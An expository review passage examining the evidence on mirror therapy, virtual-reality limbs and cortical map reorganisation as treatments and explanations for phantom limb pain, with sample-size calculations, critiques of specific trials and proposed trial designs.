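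The 172 people also seem to include many who had no phantom pain. The four trials in this comparison, by Brodie, Chan, Finn and Ramadugu, add up to about that number only if the reviewers counted all 80 of Brodie's participants. If Moseley and colleagues are right that only 15 of those 80 were in the pain comparison, the estimate is based on about 107 people in pain. Including people without pain would tend to pull the average difference towards zero.

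The 13 mm advantage over other treatments has an interval of only 2.5 mm either side, which is remarkably precise for 146 people. That would require pain scores with a standard deviation of about 8 mm, when 20 to 30 mm is more usual. Reviewers give most weight to the trials whose scores vary least, and one of the four trials, the comparison with phantom exercises by Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu and colleagues, had surprisingly uniform results. Its two groups' medians differed by 14.5 mm after four weeks, close to the pooled result. Most of the evidence for the 13 mm figure therefore probably comes from this single trial of 40 people.

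Chance could also account for the difference between the two estimates by Limakatso and colleagues, which is 8.7 mm, with a rough 95% interval of −3 to 21 mm.

The 2023 review leaves out the trial by Gunduz and colleagues, which estimated the mirror's effect more precisely than the four pooled trials together. Its standard error was about 4.8 mm on the 100 mm line, compared with 5.9 mm for the pooled trials. If the results were consistent, adding it would narrow the confidence interval for the comparison with a covered mirror from nearly 12 mm either side to about 7 mm. The average would probably also move towards zero, because Gunduz and colleagues report no benefit from the mirror.

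More recent reviews have mostly described the same trials. The 2025 review of treatment protocols by Limakatso and colleagues did not pool results. *Mirror Neurons and Pain* (2026) lists the trial by Finn and colleagues as showing an improvement and notes that the sample was small and all male. Newer trials, such as the one by Noureen and colleagues, have not solved the blinding problem either.

### How many patients a fair test needs

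A simple calculation shows why these trials keep contradicting each other. Suppose that an uncovered mirror really does reduce pain by 10 mm more than a covered one, and that scores have a standard deviation of 25 mm. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level. The number of patients needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 10² = 98.

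The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The trial needs 196 people in all, or about 245 if a fifth of them drop out. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference quadruples the sample.

| True advantage of seeing the limb | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 mm | 392 |
| 10 mm | 98 |
| 15 mm | 44 |
| 20 mm | 25 |

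Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for each patient's starting pain. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.5, for example, a trial needs about a quarter fewer patients.

No covered-mirror trial has had close to 98 patients per group. Chan and colleagues had six, Ramadugu and colleagues about 30, and Gunduz and colleagues about 56. The five covered-mirror trials described so far included a little over 200 patients with phantom pain in total, counting the 15 in Brodie's trial. A single adequate trial would need roughly that many.

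This is also a reason to be wary of Guémann's count of one positive trial in five. Even if seeing the limb does bring 10 mm of relief, most trials of this size will miss it. Guémann and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence partly to low statistical power and partly to the poor quality of the trials, and they do not conclude that mirror therapy is useless.

Small trials that do reach significance tend instead to overstate the benefit. With ten patients per group and the same spread of scores, the observed difference must be about 23 mm to be significant. If the true benefit is 10 mm, any significant benefit that such a trial finds will be more than twice the true one.

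### Trials that nobody published

This exaggeration grows if researchers mostly write up their successes. Readers would then see small trials with impressive results, even if the average effect across all the trials was slight.

Reviewers look for this bias with a funnel plot, which sets each trial's result against its precision. Small trials should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If unfavourable ones are missing, the plot has a gap where they would be. Limakatso and colleagues saw no sign of a gap in 2023, but they had only eight trials of mirror therapy, and a gap is easy to miss with so few points.

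Two years later, in their review of protocols, they thought favourable studies were probably overrepresented. They noted that patients in ordinary clinics sometimes do much less well than the published results would suggest. They suspected this was because some unfavourable studies go unpublished and some patients outside trials skip their exercises. Nobody knows how large either effect is. Selective publication would make mirror therapy as a whole look more effective than it is, including in studies with no control group, so the true benefit is probably smaller than the published benefit.

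### Replies about dose and practice

Defenders of mirror therapy can reasonably reply that the trial by Brodie and colleagues tested only one session, not a course of treatment. Guémann and colleagues also recommend that future trials use more sessions, closer together. The four-week trial by Ramadugu and colleagues found a clear benefit, which is consistent with this reply.

The trial by Gunduz and colleagues fits it less well. It used the standard dose of 15 minutes a session for four weeks, and the reflection still brought no reported benefit. Most of the successful studies of mirror therapy used a similar amount of practice, so if defenders argued that five hours is too little, they would also cast doubt on the results they rely on.

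A stronger reply is that some patients may not have done the exercises. Researchers supervised the patients in Ramadugu's trial throughout, while those in the trial by Gunduz and colleagues were meant to do half the course alone at home. If many of them stopped practising, the trial would have underestimated how much the mirror can help. In their 2025 review, Limakatso and colleagues cite research in which people who kept to a self-management programme for pain improved more than those who did not, and they suggest using software that records each session.

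That evidence has a weakness, since people whose pain is easing have more reason to keep practising. Poor adherence also affects covered-mirror patients, who may give up sooner because the exercises seem pointless. A trial would have to record practice in both groups to find out whether the reflection relieves pain or only keeps people exercising. If it only keeps them exercising, the relief would come from the practice, but the reflection would still be useful to a clinic.

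### Whether the average hides patients who benefit

Phantom pain probably has several causes, and a treatment may help with only some of them. Aternali and Katz give this as a likely reason why none of the six treatments they reviewed was consistently better than a control. Suppose the reflection reduces pain by 30 mm in a third of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average benefit is then 10 mm. Most of the trials so far were too small to detect an average that size, so they could have missed the large benefit to those patients.

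Defenders disagree about who those patients might be. Xie and colleagues write that people who have had pain for more than a year benefit more, but the effect size they give for this group, 0.46, is the same as the one they give for everyone within the first month. *Time since onset might be of essence* argues that treatment should begin early, before the pain becomes chronic. It describes a trial in 30 people who had lost a leg within the previous eight weeks. Each group had mirror therapy, either alone, with sham brain stimulation or with real stimulation. Three months after treatment, pain had fallen by an average of 5.4 points out of 10 in the group with real stimulation. The other two groups improved only modestly and still rated their pain above 5.

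These results are impressive for the combination, but they are not evidence that the reflection helps, because all 30 patients used an uncovered mirror. The trial tested what stimulation adds to it. The patients who had the mirror without real stimulation did rather poorly, even though they started early. Gunduz and colleagues, by contrast, found that the combination was no better than its parts would predict. Timing might explain the difference, since their patients had to have had phantom pain for at least three months, but so might chance, since the smaller trial had about ten people in each group. The University of Haifa's *Preventing Chronification of Phantom Limb Pain Through Mirror Therapy*, a trial of the combination, is recruiting 108 people at three sites.

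Picking out responders after a trial ends is unreliable because, with enough subgroups, one will look good by luck. Moseley and colleagues suggested replicated case series as an alternative to ever larger trials. In one version, each patient would alternate between a covered and an uncovered mirror several times, in random order, and researchers would check whether the pain falls when the reflection is visible. If a patient's pain fell every time the cover came off, natural fluctuation would be an unlikely explanation, and a dozen such patients would show that seeing the limb matters for some people. The design works only if the pain returns between periods. If one week with the mirror brings relief for months, as some patients report, pain will be just as low during the covered periods that follow.

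## Whether a more convincing virtual limb brings more relief

A mirror produces a limited illusion. The patient has to sit beside it, the reflection vanishes if the intact limb moves out of range, and the reflected hand can only copy the intact hand. A computer can draw a limb that extends from the stump, stays in view and responds when the patient tries to use it. Researchers hope this will strengthen embodiment, the feeling that a seen limb is one's own (ownership) and under one's control (agency).

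The trials so far do not show that a virtual limb relieves phantom pain better than a mirror does, though few of them have compared the two. The case for a more convincing limb is that if seeing the limb relieves the pain, a more realistic one should relieve more of it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Immersive VR for Phantom Limb Pain*, a project with leg amputees, is based on the similar hypothesis that unrealistic feedback limits how well current treatments work.

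### What moves the virtual limb

The simplest systems copy the intact limb. A camera records it, and the computer draws a mirror image on the amputated side. Annaswamy, Bahirat and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical feasibility and preliminary outcomes of a novel mixed reality system*, describe a home system of this kind for leg amputees, called Mr. MAPP. Trojan, Diers and colleagues (2013), in *An augmented reality home-training system based on the mirror training and imagery approach*, also based their system on mirror therapy. *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions and implications for treatment* points out that patients wearing a headset can see the copied limb as part of a whole virtual body and make movements too large for a mirror. But copying requires an intact limb, so it cannot help someone who has lost both arms or both legs.

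In other systems the stump controls the virtual limb. Cole and colleagues reported exploratory work with stump movement in 2009. Ambron, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Immersive Low-Cost Virtual Reality Treatment for Phantom Limb Pain*, put motion sensors on the intact leg and the stump, so that each controlled the virtual leg on its side. Perry, Armiger and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Trial of the Virtual Integration Environment to Treat Phantom Limb Pain*, used muscle signals instead, with arm amputees at Walter Reed, a US military hospital.

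Stump control could in principle work for people who have lost both limbs, and it lets people who have lost one move the two sides independently. However, a sensor on the stump cannot measure the movement of a missing foot, so the computer has to estimate part of the movement the patient sees.

A virtual limb can also move by itself, as it did for the imagery group in the trial by Lendaro and colleagues. This requires neither an intact limb nor usable muscle signals, but patients have to keep in time with the virtual limb instead of controlling it.

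Some systems add touch. In *PhantomAR* (2025), Prahm, Eckstein and colleagues describe an armband on the stump that vibrates briefly when the virtual hand grasps something. *Use of virtual reality for the management of phantom limb pain*, a systematic review, suggests that vibration may increase the relief, but the supporting studies are weak.

The virtual limb does not have to look like the intact one either. Many phantoms seem to shrink towards the stump, which researchers call telescoping. Thøgersen and colleagues (2020) adapted the virtual limb to each patient.

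### Augmented reality after a month with a mirror

The best comparison of a mirror with a virtual limb comes from Rothgangel, Braun and colleagues (2018), in *Traditional and augmented reality mirror therapy for patients with chronic phantom limb pain*. They randomised 75 people who had lost a leg, typically about three and a half years earlier, into three groups. Two groups began with four weeks of ordinary mirror therapy. One of them then switched to a remotely delivered augmented-reality version on a tablet for six weeks, while the other continued with the mirror alone. The third group exercised the intact leg without a mirror throughout.

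After four weeks, mirror therapy had not reduced pain significantly more than the exercises. Augmented reality then had no detectable additional effect at ten weeks or six months. The trial scored 8 out of 10 in the Physiotherapy Evidence Database, losing points only because patients and therapists knew which treatment they were using.

The first result does not rule out a benefit from mirror therapy. According to *COVID-19: A catalyst for change in virtual health care utilization for persons with limb loss*, pain fell by an average of 26.3% with mirror therapy and 6.9% with exercises, which would be about 1.5 and 0.4 points from the starting average of 5.7 out of 10. A real difference of about one point could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a trial of this size.

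The comparison with augmented reality had even fewer patients, 26 against 25. If pain scores at follow-up varied as much as they did at the start, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the smallest difference the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was

2.8 × 2.1 × √(1/26 + 1/25) ≈ 1.6 points.

This makes a large advantage for the tablet unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Everyone in the comparison had just finished a month of mirror therapy, so the trial tested what augmented reality adds to that therapy, not how well it works alone.

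Rothgangel and colleagues attributed the disappointing result to weak embodiment, because patients did not feel that the limb on the screen was theirs. That could be right, but a supporter of virtual limbs would explain any negative result this way. The trial supports the explanation only if it measured embodiment and found more relief in patients who felt more of it. Poor adherence is a less likely explanation, because in a feasibility study alongside the trial, 56% of patients met the guidelines for the remote treatment, compared with 31% for traditional mirror therapy.

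One result favoured the plain mirror. At six months, episodes of phantom pain were shorter in the mirror group than in the exercise group (p = 0.019) and the augmented-reality group (p = 0.050). But the researchers measured the intensity, frequency and duration of pain at three follow-ups, which makes nine comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). The real chance is lower because the measures are related, but still too high to put much weight on this finding.

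In the trial, mirror therapy also appeared to help women, people with telescoping and people whose phantom pain had a motor component. Rothgangel and Bekrater-Bodmann, in *Mirror therapy versus augmented/virtual reality applications*, propose that how a patient perceives the phantom may influence whether treatment works. The evidence conflicts at least on telescoping, since Foell and colleagues had found that patients with more telescoping got less relief from mirror therapy.

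### The missing trial of a headset against a mirror

A tablet shows the limb on a small screen, so a headset might still do better. In *Virtual Reality for Phantom Limb Pain*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Research and Development proposed to develop a headset treatment and compare it with mirror therapy. The completed study had one group of 15 people and no mirror group. In the published account, *A Virtual Reality Intervention for the Treatment of Phantom Limb Pain* (2019), veterans turned a pedal while a virtual body with both legs cycled at the same speed. This design can show whether veterans will use the system, but not whether it works better than a mirror.

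A registered trial of 75 people who have lost a leg below the knee will not settle the question either. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The influence of virtual reality approach on phantom pain in trans tibial amputation*, both groups receive physiotherapy that includes a mirror, phantom exercises and nerve stimulation, and one group also uses virtual reality. If that group does better, the extra treatment time could be the reason.

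### Virtual legs against relaxing scenery

Distraction is the main rival explanation for the pain relief patients get from a virtual limb in a headset. Virtual reality also reduces pain during wound dressing changes, when patients don't need to see a replacement limb. A fair test should therefore compare a virtual limb with something equally absorbing without one.

Ambron, Buxbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Reality Treatment Displaying the Missing Leg Improves Phantom Limb Pain*, made a first attempt to test this with seven people who had lost a leg below the knee. The patients spent five to seven sessions in a virtual world where they did not need to move their legs, then 10 to 12 sessions playing games in which they controlled a virtual body with two intact legs. Both treatments reduced pain. The leg games also reduced depression, anxiety and the extent to which pain interfered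 with daily life, but the games always came second and involved more sessions, so extra time and practice could explain these gains.

The group then randomly assigned 36 leg amputees to eight sessions of either the leg games or a commercial pain programme of pleasant virtual scenes. *Efficacy and mechanisms of virtual reality treatment of phantom leg pain* (Ambron, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, reports a benefit "in particular for active treatment" but gives no figures. In 2026 the investigators repeated the claim in a TrialX listing for a home version of the trial, again without figures.

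In a smaller analysis from the same research group, *Evaluating virtual reality therapy for phantom limb pain*, Scanlon, Kelkar and colleagues (2026) studied 11 leg amputees who had brain scans before and after treatment. Pain fell with both the leg games and the scenery, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.077). That p-value is probably too low, because the analysis apparently treated 96 pain ratings from the 11 people as independent, although ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other. With so few patients, the result is compatible with either a worthwhile advantage for the leg games or none.

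The full results may well confirm an advantage, but its cause will remain unclear because the groups differed in what they saw, how much effort they made and how much they exercised. According to the registry entry from the trial's sponsor, Albert Einstein Healthcare Network, patients in the leg-games group spent at least half of each one-hour session on games that required large, forceful leg movements. Those in the other group kept their legs still and saw no virtual body. Nobody was blind to the treatment, although the scenery was a plausible treatment that had reduced pain in other studies. The sponsor later listed the trial as completed in April 2025 with 46 people enrolled, ten more than the abstract covers.

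### Relief during a session and relief weeks later

If a virtual limb works by distraction, it should relieve pain mainly while the patient is using it, but if it retrains the brain, some of the relief should last until the next session. Many of the most striking results come from ratings taken during a session or right after it.

Relief can look much larger in pain ratings taken after a session than in those taken before one. *XR Serious Games for Phantom Limb Pain, Neurofunctional Recovery, and Prosthetic Adoption* (Farhan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of games for amputees, describes two patients treated by Ambron and colleagues in 2018. Five of the patients' six ratings after a session were zero, but pain before the sessions fell by only 22% in one patient and 67% in the other. The review also reports a 90% fall on a scale of drawn faces that lasted only about 24 hours.

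Virtual limbs that copy the intact limb have had mixed results over longer periods. Kulkarni and colleagues gave nine arm amputees three sessions of a ball-tracking task over three months. Most had slightly less pain, but the change was not significant, and pain episodes were as frequent and as long as before. Three sessions are very few, so this is weak evidence against the method.

*A novel mixed reality system to manage phantom pain in-home* (Annapureddy, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2023) reported better results when patients used Mr. MAPP for a month. By the fourth week, pain before exercise had fallen by 25%, which suggests some relief lasted between sessions. Average current pain also fell, from 1.75 to 1.125 on a scale from 0 to 5 (p = 0.011).

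Farhan and colleagues report 11 patients, but averages of exactly 1.75 and 1.125 are impossible with 11 whole-number scores and possible with eight. The published p-value also fits five of eight people improving by one step and three not changing. The result is encouraging but small, and there was no control group. In the earlier pilot by Annaswamy and colleagues, only four of seven patients finished the month, and their pain scores showed no clear trend.

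Yoshimura and colleagues treated one patient, a 42-year-old who had been in pain for nine years, alternating periods with and without virtual reality. On a 220-point questionnaire, the pain score was 147 before treatment and 128 during the first period of virtual reality. It fell to 93 when treatment stopped and was 100 when treatment resumed.

Distraction alone would not explain the low score during the break. The benefit may have built up and lasted, or the patient may have been improving anyway. By then the patient was also using the amputated arm much more in daily life, for cooking, writing and carrying a grandchild, which may have helped.

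Novelty could wear off too. Farhan and colleagues describe four amputees who had a system at home for a year. The recommended dose was eight sessions a month, but patients did anywhere from none to 11. One had stopped by the seventh month. Patients may stop because they are bored, because the treatment has failed or because it has worked, so we can't tell from these figures whether novelty mattered.

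### An arm or a tentacle

If embodiment relieves pain, a limb that looks human should work better than one that does not. If relief comes from trying to move the phantom, the limb's appearance should make no difference. Researchers could test this with PhantomAR, which can replace the virtual arm with a tentacle. The patient sees the room through a headset, with the virtual limb attached to the stump. The same muscle signals that open and close the hand make the tentacle extend and retract.

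Prahm and colleagues tried virtual limbs with eight people who had lost a hand or forearm. In one visit, the patients spent about an hour exploring eight short scenes, where they walked around, picked virtual fruit and connected pipes with both hands. Median phantom pain fell from 5 to 2 out of 10, and every patient had improved by the end, although two felt more pain partway through. Four had tried mirror therapy before, and it had not worked for any of them.

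Prahm and colleagues did not tell patients what effect to expect on their pain, but people asked to rate their phantom pain three times in one visit can probably guess. None of the patients had used mixed reality before, so novelty and distraction could account for much of the relief. The researchers raise distraction as a possibility. They did not follow the patients after that day.

The published p-value for the fall in pain, below 0.001, cannot be right. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the direction and relative size of each patient's change. With eight patients, the lowest possible exact two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 2⁸, or about 0.008, even if all of them improve. The improvement is still unlikely to be a chance fluctuation around zero, but without a control group we cannot tell what caused it.

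Patients felt in full control of the tentacle, with a median agency score of 3 on a scale that appears to run from −3 to 3. Their sense of owning it varied more. Prahm and colleagues call ownership moderate, although its median of 2.5 is close to the top of that scale. Patients said the limb did not have to be a hand, but they preferred the human arm.

These answers suggest that people can accept a very strange limb as long as it moves as they intend. The article does not report pain separately for the arm and the tentacle, so we can't tell whether the tentacle relieves pain as well as the arm does. A simple follow-up study could give each patient arm-only and tentacle-only sessions on different days, in random order, and compare pain the next morning.

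Prahm and colleagues also measured skin temperature, which rose by about 1 °C on the stump. Farhan and colleagues interpret this as a bodily effect of feeling that the virtual limb is one's own. Exercise is a simpler explanation, since the patients' intact arms also warmed, by 0.6 °C, and so did the arms of people without an amputation. The temperature change was not significantly related to the change in pain.

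### Graded motor imagery at the hospital bedside

A headset can also deliver all three stages of graded motor imagery. Roznik, Crooks and colleagues (2025), in *Treating Lower Phantom Limb Pain in the Postoperative Acute Care Setting*, offered such a program to people in a Winnipeg hospital soon after a leg amputation. Patients first judged whether pictured limbs were left or right, then imagined movements guided by recordings. In the last stage, they sat in a virtual hospital room and watched a virtual body slowly move both legs while imagining and attempting the same movements with the phantom.

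The main difficulty was finding patients. The researchers screened 52 people and enrolled six, of whom four finished. Seventeen had left the hospital or transferred within three days of the operation, and five eligible people declined because they felt overwhelmed. The four who finished needed three to five sessions averaging about 20 minutes each. Most participants found the program enjoyable and helpful, and the only adverse event was fatigue in the phantom limb.

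The study shows that some patients can use a headset at the bedside, but it was not designed to test pain relief. It also let patients complete a stage of treatment in one day, whereas the original course gives each stage two weeks. Roznik and colleagues write that graded motor imagery has outperformed placebo, but the three trials in people with phantom pain compared it with routine care. *Treating Lower Phantom Limb Pain in the Postoperative Acute Care Setting Using Virtual Reality* (El-Gabalawy, Crooks and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for further phases, including a randomised trial.

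The researchers also excluded eight people with major amputations of both legs. A mirror cannot help these patients, but the program's last stage does not depend on copying an intact leg, so including them would use one of the clearest advantages of a virtual body.

### What the reviews combine

In July 2021, Vassantachart, Yeo and Chau searched for studies of virtual and augmented reality and found 20. One was a randomised controlled trial and another was a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient tries more than one treatment. Thirteen were case series with no comparison.

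Five years later, a review by Farhan and colleagues found much the same. Of its 24 studies of games for amputees, ten reported figures for phantom pain. The reviewers did not pool the results because the systems, patients, doses and pain scales differed too much. None of the ten studies had an untreated group or a group on another treatment, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the pain evidence as very low.

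The abstract nevertheless reports "consistent PLP reduction" (PLP is phantom limb pain) and effect sizes of 0.9 to 1.3 for systems that patients control with their stump muscles. Those figures measure change within the treated patients, so they are not comparable with the between-group effect sizes for mirror therapy in the previous section. The review's pain evidence also includes no randomised trials, so it leaves out both Rothgangel's trial and Lendaro's. We would expect consistent improvement across uncontrolled studies if virtual limbs relieved pain, but also if they didn't, because patients who joined during a bad spell would tend to improve anyway.

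### A sham that keeps the game

To separate embodiment from distraction, a trial should give everyone the same game and change only the limb. Suppose that patients in three groups use the same muscle signals to pick up the same virtual fruit. The first group sees a virtual arm that responds at once. The second sees the arm respond about a second late, which should weaken the feeling of control. The third sees no arm, and the fruit simply moves when the right muscles contract. The explanations then predict different results a month after treatment:

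| Main source of relief | Responsive arm | Delayed arm | No arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Most relief | Less relief | Less relief |
| Seeing any arm | Relief | Similar relief | Less relief |
| Trying to move the phantom | Relief | Similar relief | Similar relief |
| Distraction during the game | Little lasting relief | Little lasting relief | Little lasting relief |

The delay could spoil the comparison by making the game frustrating. The researchers would need to slow the game down for everyone and check that the groups enjoyed it equally, expected similar benefits and practised for as long. They should also ask participants about ownership and agency, to confirm that the delay had weakened them. Several weeks of sessions would give the novelty time to fade.

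Some earlier systems may have unintentionally had lags close to those in the delayed condition. Prahm and colleagues estimate PhantomAR's delay at under 50 milliseconds, though they did not measure it directly. They cite delays of 500 to 800 milliseconds in other systems that used motion sensors. If embodiment matters, results from the slower systems may underestimate how much pain relief a responsive limb can bring.

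By the same calculation as for the covered mirror, such a trial would need about 98 people per group, or 294 in all, to detect a 10 mm difference on the 100 mm line. The software is a smaller obstacle, because the racing game that Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues used in 2016 already works without a visible limb.

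## Whether relief follows a change in the brain's map of the body

Researchers have justified mirrors, imagined movement and virtual limbs with much the same claim, that amputation distorts the brain's map of the body, the distortion causes pain, and the treatment corrects the map. *Exploring changes in the brain associated with recovery* (2014), a commentary on a study discussed below, describes mirror therapy in these terms, with the sight of an intact limb substituting for the missing sense of position. *EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain*, a recent pilot trial, still lists the claim among the leading explanations of phantom pain.

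Brain scans can test the claim. If it is right, people with phantom pain should have altered maps, and the maps should recover as the pain eases.

### The map and the vacant hand area

The map lies in the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip on each side of the brain that receives touch and position signals from the opposite half of the body. The foot is represented near the top of the strip, the hand further down and the face below the hand. Each finger has its own place within the hand area. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and colleagues mapped the strip in humans by stimulating the brains of awake patients, who reported feelings in particular body parts. According to *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (Makin and Flor, 2020), stimulating this strip did not cause pain, which counts against any theory that traces phantom pain to the strip alone.

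After an arm amputation, the hand area of the brain's map loses its main input. Experiments on monkeys suggested that this area then starts responding to touch on the face. *Perceptual correlates of massive cortical reorganization* (Ramachandran, Rogers-Ramachandran and Stewart, 1992) discusses monkeys whose brains had received no signals from one arm for 12 years. The arm's part of the map responded to touch on the lower face, a change that extended over 10 to 14 mm. Earlier experiments had found changes of only 1 or 2 mm.

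Ramachandran's group wondered whether human amputees would feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand, and some do report this. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, suspect that suggestion explains many of these reports, because the experimenters asked people directly about sensations in the phantom. Later researchers also touched other parts of the body, suggested sensations in the intact hand or tested people with no amputation, and found that the effect was not unique to amputees.

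The reorganisation account of phantom pain also holds that the brain continues to treat activity in the hand area as coming from the hand, so signals from the face are felt as pain in the phantom hand. Nobody has explained why ordinary touch signals should hurt when they arrive in the hand area.

### Thirteen amputees and a very strong correlation

The main evidence for that last step comes from *Phantom-limb pain as a perceptual correlate of cortical reorganization following arm amputation* (Flor, Elbert and colleagues, 1995). Flor and colleagues predicted the opposite of influential theories of the time, which held that reorganisation protected people from pain. They tested 13 people who had lost an arm an average of 24 years earlier, eight of whom had phantom pain.

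The researchers tapped each side of the face and the thumb and little finger of the intact hand, and located the brain's response from its magnetic field. They could not tap the missing hand, so they assumed its area mirrored the intact hand's area on the other side of the brain. They measured reorganisation by how far the face's response had shifted towards the hand area, compared with the intact side.

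The average shift was 2.05 cm in people with phantom pain and 0.43 cm in people without it. Across all 13 people, the correlation between the shift and the intensity of phantom pain was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Stump pain, non-painful phantom sensations and telescoping were unrelated to the shift.

A correlation of 0.93 is almost too strong, because random error in measuring either pain or the brain weakens the correlation between the two. If each measure had a reliability of 0.85, even a perfect underlying relationship would on average appear as a correlation of about 0.85. Flor and colleagues also chose the 13 people from 65 they had interviewed by telephone, so that the sample covered a wide range of pain. This is a sensible way to look for a relationship, but it produces a larger correlation than a random sample of amputees would. With 13 people, the 95% interval runs from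 about 0.78 to 0.98, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the result, but the true relationship is probably weaker than the published one.

The shift is hard to interpret because the study measured where the face's response was but only inferred where the missing hand's area had been. In an article for the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), Makin points out that to prove maladaptive reorganisation, researchers have to show that the lips' area has moved into the missing hand's area, not just that it has shifted.

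### Activity in the missing hand's own area

In 2013, Makin and colleagues looked at that territory directly. They scanned 18 people who had lost an arm an average of 18 years earlier, 22 people with two hands and 11 people born without one hand. The participants moved different body parts in the scanner instead of being touched. The amputees moved the phantom hand, and the researchers checked the stump muscles when they doubted that someone was trying.

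The missing hand's brain area responded about as strongly as the same area in two-handed people who moved their non-dominant hand. The response was stronger in amputees with a worse history of phantom pain (correlation 0.67). Lip movements produced no more activity there than in two-handed people, and that activity did not correlate significantly with pain (0.17).

These results don't entirely contradict those of Flor and colleagues. With 17 usable scans, the 95% interval for the lip correlation runs from about −0.34 to 0.60, which excludes a relationship as strong as the one from 1995 but not a moderate one. The published test of whether pain was more closely related to hand activity than to lip activity gave a one-sided p-value of 0.045, and the two-sided value is about 0.09. The two teams also measured pain differently. Flor's team asked how intense it was, while Makin's divided the intensity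 by a code for how often it occurred, so that constant pain counted for more than occasional attacks.

Later studies from the same laboratory also linked pain to activity in the missing hand's area. *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand* (Kikkert, Johansen-Berg and colleagues, 2018) found the link again, and a 2019 study of 15 amputees found a correlation of 0.55. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) used a more powerful scanner and still found separate areas of the brain for the missing fingers decades after the amputation.

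The lips' place in the brain's map does seem to shift a little in many amputees. Scans reproduced by Makin and Flor show an average shift of 8 mm towards the hand area, which is 63 mm from the lip area. The lip response therefore stays within the face's part of the map. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) concluded that phantom pain is independent of this remapping.

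### Three people scanned before and after losing an arm

All of those studies compared amputees with other people, so none could show what an amputee's map had looked like before the operation. For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues recruited people whose amputation was already planned. Over seven years they found 18 candidates, scanned six before surgery and completed the study with three.

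Each of the three had two scans before the amputation and two more, three and six months after it. One also had a scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. In the scanner they tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. Sixteen people without amputations had scans on a similar schedule, to show how much the map varies when the arm is intact.

The hand and lip maps showed only small and mostly temporary changes, and the lips did not spread into the hand area in anyone. The researchers also trained a program to tell pairs of fingers apart using the scans taken before surgery, then tested it on scans of the same people moving their phantom fingers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the final scans, the program was right about 90% of the time for two of the participants and 67% for the one scanned after five years, who could move the fingers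 only with difficulty even before the operation.

Schone and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies seemed to find a takeover. Many assigned each spot in the map to whichever body part activated it most, without testing the missing hand. Suppose that moving the phantom hand raises activity at some spot by 10 units, moving the lips raises it by 1 and moving the feet raises it by 0.5. The spot belongs to the hand, but researchers who test only the lips and feet will assign it to the lips. This criticism does not apply to Flor's 1995 study, which measured the position of the lip response rather than assigning each spot to a body part.

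Defenders of reorganisation have long argued that a preserved hand map and a shifted lip map can coexist. Flor and Makin took roughly this position in their joint 2020 review, treating the two findings as possibly complementary. They also report unpublished data from Flor's laboratory on ten amputees with phantom pain, in whom the pain was worse the closer the lip response was to the hand area (a correlation of −0.79). Defenders can also object to using movement to test the map, because trying to move a phantom finger sends a command that may itself activate the finger's place in the map, whatever has happened to the signals that used to arrive from the skin. Schone and colleagues agree that such commands probably maintain the map, but they take this as evidence that the map does not depend on incoming signals.

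The scans taken before and after surgery make it very unlikely that the face takes over much of the missing limb's area in the brain's map, at least in people like these three. All three had vivid phantoms that they could move, and people with frozen phantoms might differ. Three people are also far too few to test whether a small shift in the lips' area is associated with more pain, so that weaker version of the reorganisation account remains possible.

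### Scans before and after treatment

If the shift causes the pain, reversing it should bring relief. MacIver, Lloyd and Kelly (2008), in *Phantom limb pain, cortical re-organisation and the therapeutic effect of mental imagery*, scanned 13 arm amputees before and after six weeks of imagined movement. Before training, pursing the lips produced activity that spread from the lip area into the hand area, and the spread was related to pain. After training, pain had fallen significantly and the spread had disappeared. Patients whose constant pain fell most also had the largest change in the map, but relief from sudden attacks of pain was unrelated to that change. Scientific American adds that the patients practised during daily periods of relaxation, which could have helped by itself.

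Foell, Bekrater-Bodmann and colleagues (2014) found something similar with mirror therapy. Thirteen arm amputees practised daily for four weeks, and their pain fell by an average of 27%. In the 11 who had scans, greater relief was associated with a greater reversal of the shift. Greater relief was also associated with less activity in the inferior parietal cortex, a region involved in the feeling that a seen limb belongs to oneself, so the sensory map was not the only thing that changed.

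There is less evidence for augmented reality. *The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees* (Montgomery, Pate and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Thøgersen and colleagues (2020) of people with a telescoped phantom arm. Patients used their stump muscles to control a virtual hand in a course of eight 45-minute sessions. Seven of the eight people enrolled completed the course, one of them in virtual instead of augmented reality. Pain fell by 32%. The lip response moved about 4.6 mm back towards its normal position, but only five people had scans good enough to measure this, and the change was not quite statistically significant.

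Chan, Bilger and colleagues (2019) studied mirror therapy in nine leg amputees. Before treatment, pictures of feet activated sensory and motor areas of the brain more in the amputees than in people without amputations. After four weeks of therapy, this response had weakened and pain had fallen by 46%.

None of the four studies had a group of amputees who received a different treatment or none. They were also so small that only a strong correlation could reach statistical significance:

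| Treatment | People with usable scans | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | 13 | 0.55 |
| Mirror therapy, arm amputees | 11 | 0.60 |
| Mirror therapy, leg amputees | 9 | 0.67 |
| Augmented reality | 5 | 0.88 |

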